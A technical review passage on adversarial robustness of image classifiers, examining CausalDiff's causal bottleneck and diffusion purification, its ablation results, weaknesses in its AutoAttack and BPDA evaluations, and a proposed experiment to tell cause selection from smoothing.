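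In CiiV's ablation, the score varied strongly with the amount of randomness. CiiV applies a random exposure shift to each image and averages N shifted versions, so a smaller N makes the input noisier. Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, the network scored 37.87% with N = 5, 43.23% with the default N = 3, and 57.25% with N = 1. Tang and colleagues suggest that less averaging suppresses more of the confounding patterns, but the same trend would appear if random inputs made the attack less effective.

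Averaging gradients over noise draws (EOT) only partly overcomes the network's randomness, because the network draws new noise when it classifies the finished adversarial example. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) therefore likens EOT to a transfer attack between two versions of the same network. Experiments with fixed random draws supported this comparison, since the EOT gradient matched the true gradient only slightly better than a gradient from another draw did.

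### How CausalDiff works

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CausalDiff*, instead aimed to model how images arise and then infer the causes of a given image. In their causal graph, content C causes the label, and content and style S together cause the image. (They call these factors S and Z, respectively.) For a horse, content includes the eyes, ears and nose, and style includes the colour of the coat and the background.

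The generator is a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images and can create new ones by starting from pure noise. In CausalDiff, the two factors steer it: style rescales the values inside the network, and content shifts them. An encoder estimates both factors from an image, and a classifier predicts the label from content alone. The training objective is:

minimise −I(C;Y) − I(C,S;X) + I(C;S) + βI(C,S;X)

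The first term rewards content for predicting the label. The second rewards the two factors for retaining enough information to reconstruct the image. The third penalises overlap between them, and the fourth is the usual compression penalty. The second and fourth terms contain the same quantity with opposite signs, but Zhang and colleagues approximate each with its own bound. They gave reconstruction a weight of 1 and compression a weight of 0.01, so this bottleneck relies mainly on separating information rather than discarding it.

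The penalty on overlap between content and style does not determine which of them a non-robust feature ends up in. Suppose a faint pattern matches the label in 90% of images. If content records the label and style records the pattern, they share 0.531 bits, which the objective penalises. Training can remove the overlap in two ways that get the same score. It can move the pattern into content, where the classifier may use it, or it can make style record only whether the pattern is the usual one for the class. A defence needs the second solution, because then an attacker who reverses the pattern changes only style.

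CausalDiff classifies a possibly attacked image in three steps:

1. **Purification.** It adjusts the image in five steps to make it more probable according to the diffusion model, which should remove the perturbation.
2. **Causal inference.** Starting from the encoder's estimates, it adjusts content and style in ten steps so that the diffusion model reconstructs the purified image better.
3. **Classification.** It predicts the label from the resulting content.

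This takes about five seconds per image on one graphics card, compared with 0.011 seconds for an ordinary network.

### What CausalDiff's results owe to the bottleneck

Zhang and colleagues report an average robust accuracy of 86.39% on 512 CIFAR-10 test images across three attacks: AutoAttack with an L∞ budget of 8/255, AutoAttack with an L2 budget of 0.5, and StAdv, which shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their values. The table shows the robust accuracy when they leave out parts of the method.

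| Version | Clean | AutoAttack, L∞ | AutoAttack, L2 | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 90.23% | 83.01% | 86.33% | 89.84% |
| Purification and an ordinary classifier | 83.20% | 74.61% | 75.59% | 82.23% |
| Causal inference without purification | 91.21% | 69.14% | 84.96% | 91.21% |
| Encoder and classifier only | 91.99% | 0.00% | 0.00% | – |
| Adversarial training (L∞) | 93.36% | 70.90% | 69.73% | 2.93% |

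StAdv raises CausalDiff's average accuracy under attack but is weak evidence of its robustness. It lowered the full method's accuracy by 0.39 points, or two images out of 512, and did not lower the accuracy of the version without purification, so the attack may simply have failed. The adversarially trained network averages only 47.85%, mainly because StAdv defeats it almost completely. Under the L∞ attack alone, CausalDiff leads that network by 12 points.

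The fourth row matters most for the question of non-robust features. The encoder learned its content factor from the causal bottleneck objective, yet the classifier that uses this factor directly has no robustness. If training had removed the non-robust features from content, some robustness should have remained. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the encoder is imprecise for images slightly different from the training images. Bottleneck encoders usually have this problem, and the causal objective did not solve it.

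The robustness therefore comes from the two adjustment steps at test time, both of which use the diffusion model. Purification with an ordinary classifier already reaches 74.61% under the L∞ attack, and causal inference adds another 8.4 points. To isolate the effect of the penalty on overlap, Zhang and colleagues trained a version without it, which scored 65.04%, compared with 69.14% for the version with it. This comparison is the clearest measure of what the separation itself contributes, but it comes from a single small sample of 512 images, and the difference amounts to 21 of them.

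The causal inference step starts from the encoder's estimates, which an attacker can control completely, and takes ten steps with a learning rate of 0.00001. If these steps barely move the content factor, adversarial examples made against the encoder alone should also fool the version without purification. A score of 69.14% would then mean that the extra steps had interfered with the attack. Zhang and colleagues do not report testing whether such examples transfer.

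They also ran an experiment on artificial data, drawing eight content numbers and eight style numbers for each of 2,000 points. The label depended on content alone, and the input was a random mixture of both. At the largest budget, the model that separated the two factors kept 71.8% accuracy, compared with 61.4% for one that did not. But they drew content and style independently, so style carried no information about the label. The experiment therefore shows that separation can help a network ignore irrelevant input, but does not test whether it removes a misleading predictor.

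### Later tests of related defences

CausalDiff seems not to have been tested independently, and the only later results for CausalIB come from a 2025 extension by most of the same researchers (Yan and colleagues). Zhang and colleagues did test an older causal defence, CausalAdv, whose developers had reported more than 50% accuracy under AutoAttack. In their tests, two versions scored 24.36% and 8.76% at the same perturbation budget. The difference may come from how Zhang and colleagues trained the networks, but it makes the original gains less certain.

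Other researchers have repeatedly found diffusion-based purification less robust than earlier measurements suggested. The best-known example is DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and lets a diffusion model remove it. Its accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 was originally reported as 71.29%. A later estimate was 51.13%, and a stronger attack in *ADBM* (2024), designed for this kind of defence, lowered it to 45.83%.

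Most of the evidence for CausalDiff comes from AutoAttack, which may also be the wrong tool for testing it. *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024) cites a finding by Lee and Kim (2023) that AutoAttack may not evaluate diffusion purification effectively. In the paper's own comparison, purification did better than adversarial training under AutoAttack but worse under PGD with EOT.

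Zhang and colleagues ran one attack with EOT, averaging over 20 draws, and CausalDiff scored 88.48%. But that attack, BPDA, replaces the parts of a defence that are hard to differentiate with a simple approximation. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) found that BPDA with 20 draws failed against purification based on DDPM, the type of diffusion model that CausalDiff uses. PGD with exact gradients cut the accuracy of such defences to 35.48% for L∞ perturbations and 68.23% for L2 ones. Zhang and colleagues passed gradients through their whole method for AutoAttack, but they do not mention averaging them over its random draws. Until someone tests CausalDiff with both full gradients and averaging, the 83.01% is best read as an upper limit.

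### An experiment that would separate selection from smoothing

Artificial images could show whether a causal penalty selects causes or merely smooths the network. Tang and colleagues' toy data set is a good starting point. It contains triangles, squares and circles, along with small blocks that have the shape's usual colour 80% of the time. The existing test on it doesn't settle this, because the attack used a budget of 128/255, sixteen times the usual one for photographs. An attacker with that budget can erase the shapes too, so the colours are spurious but not especially fragile.

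In a better test, a faint mark that an attacker could change would determine the label, and a spurious colour too strong for the attacker to change would match the label 80% of the time. A penalty that selects causes should make a network rely on the mark, even though this makes the network easier to attack. A penalty that only smooths the network's response should push it towards the colour, which it can use without its output changing as sharply with the input.

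The experiment would compare three networks: one with VIB alone, one with CausalIB's penalty added, and one with an ordinary smoothing penalty adjusted to give an equally smooth response. It would then randomise the colours in the test images and measure how much accuracy each network loses without any attack. If CausalIB loses less than the smoothing network, its penalty selects causes, but if they lose the same amount, smoothing is enough to explain its effect.

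For photographs, the stricter relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues offers a more direct test. An ordinary network trained on their relabelled images got 43.7% of normal test images right by using non-robust features, although the robust ones pointed to the wrong class. If a training method removed the non-robust features, the network should learn the robust ones instead and get nearly every normal image wrong.
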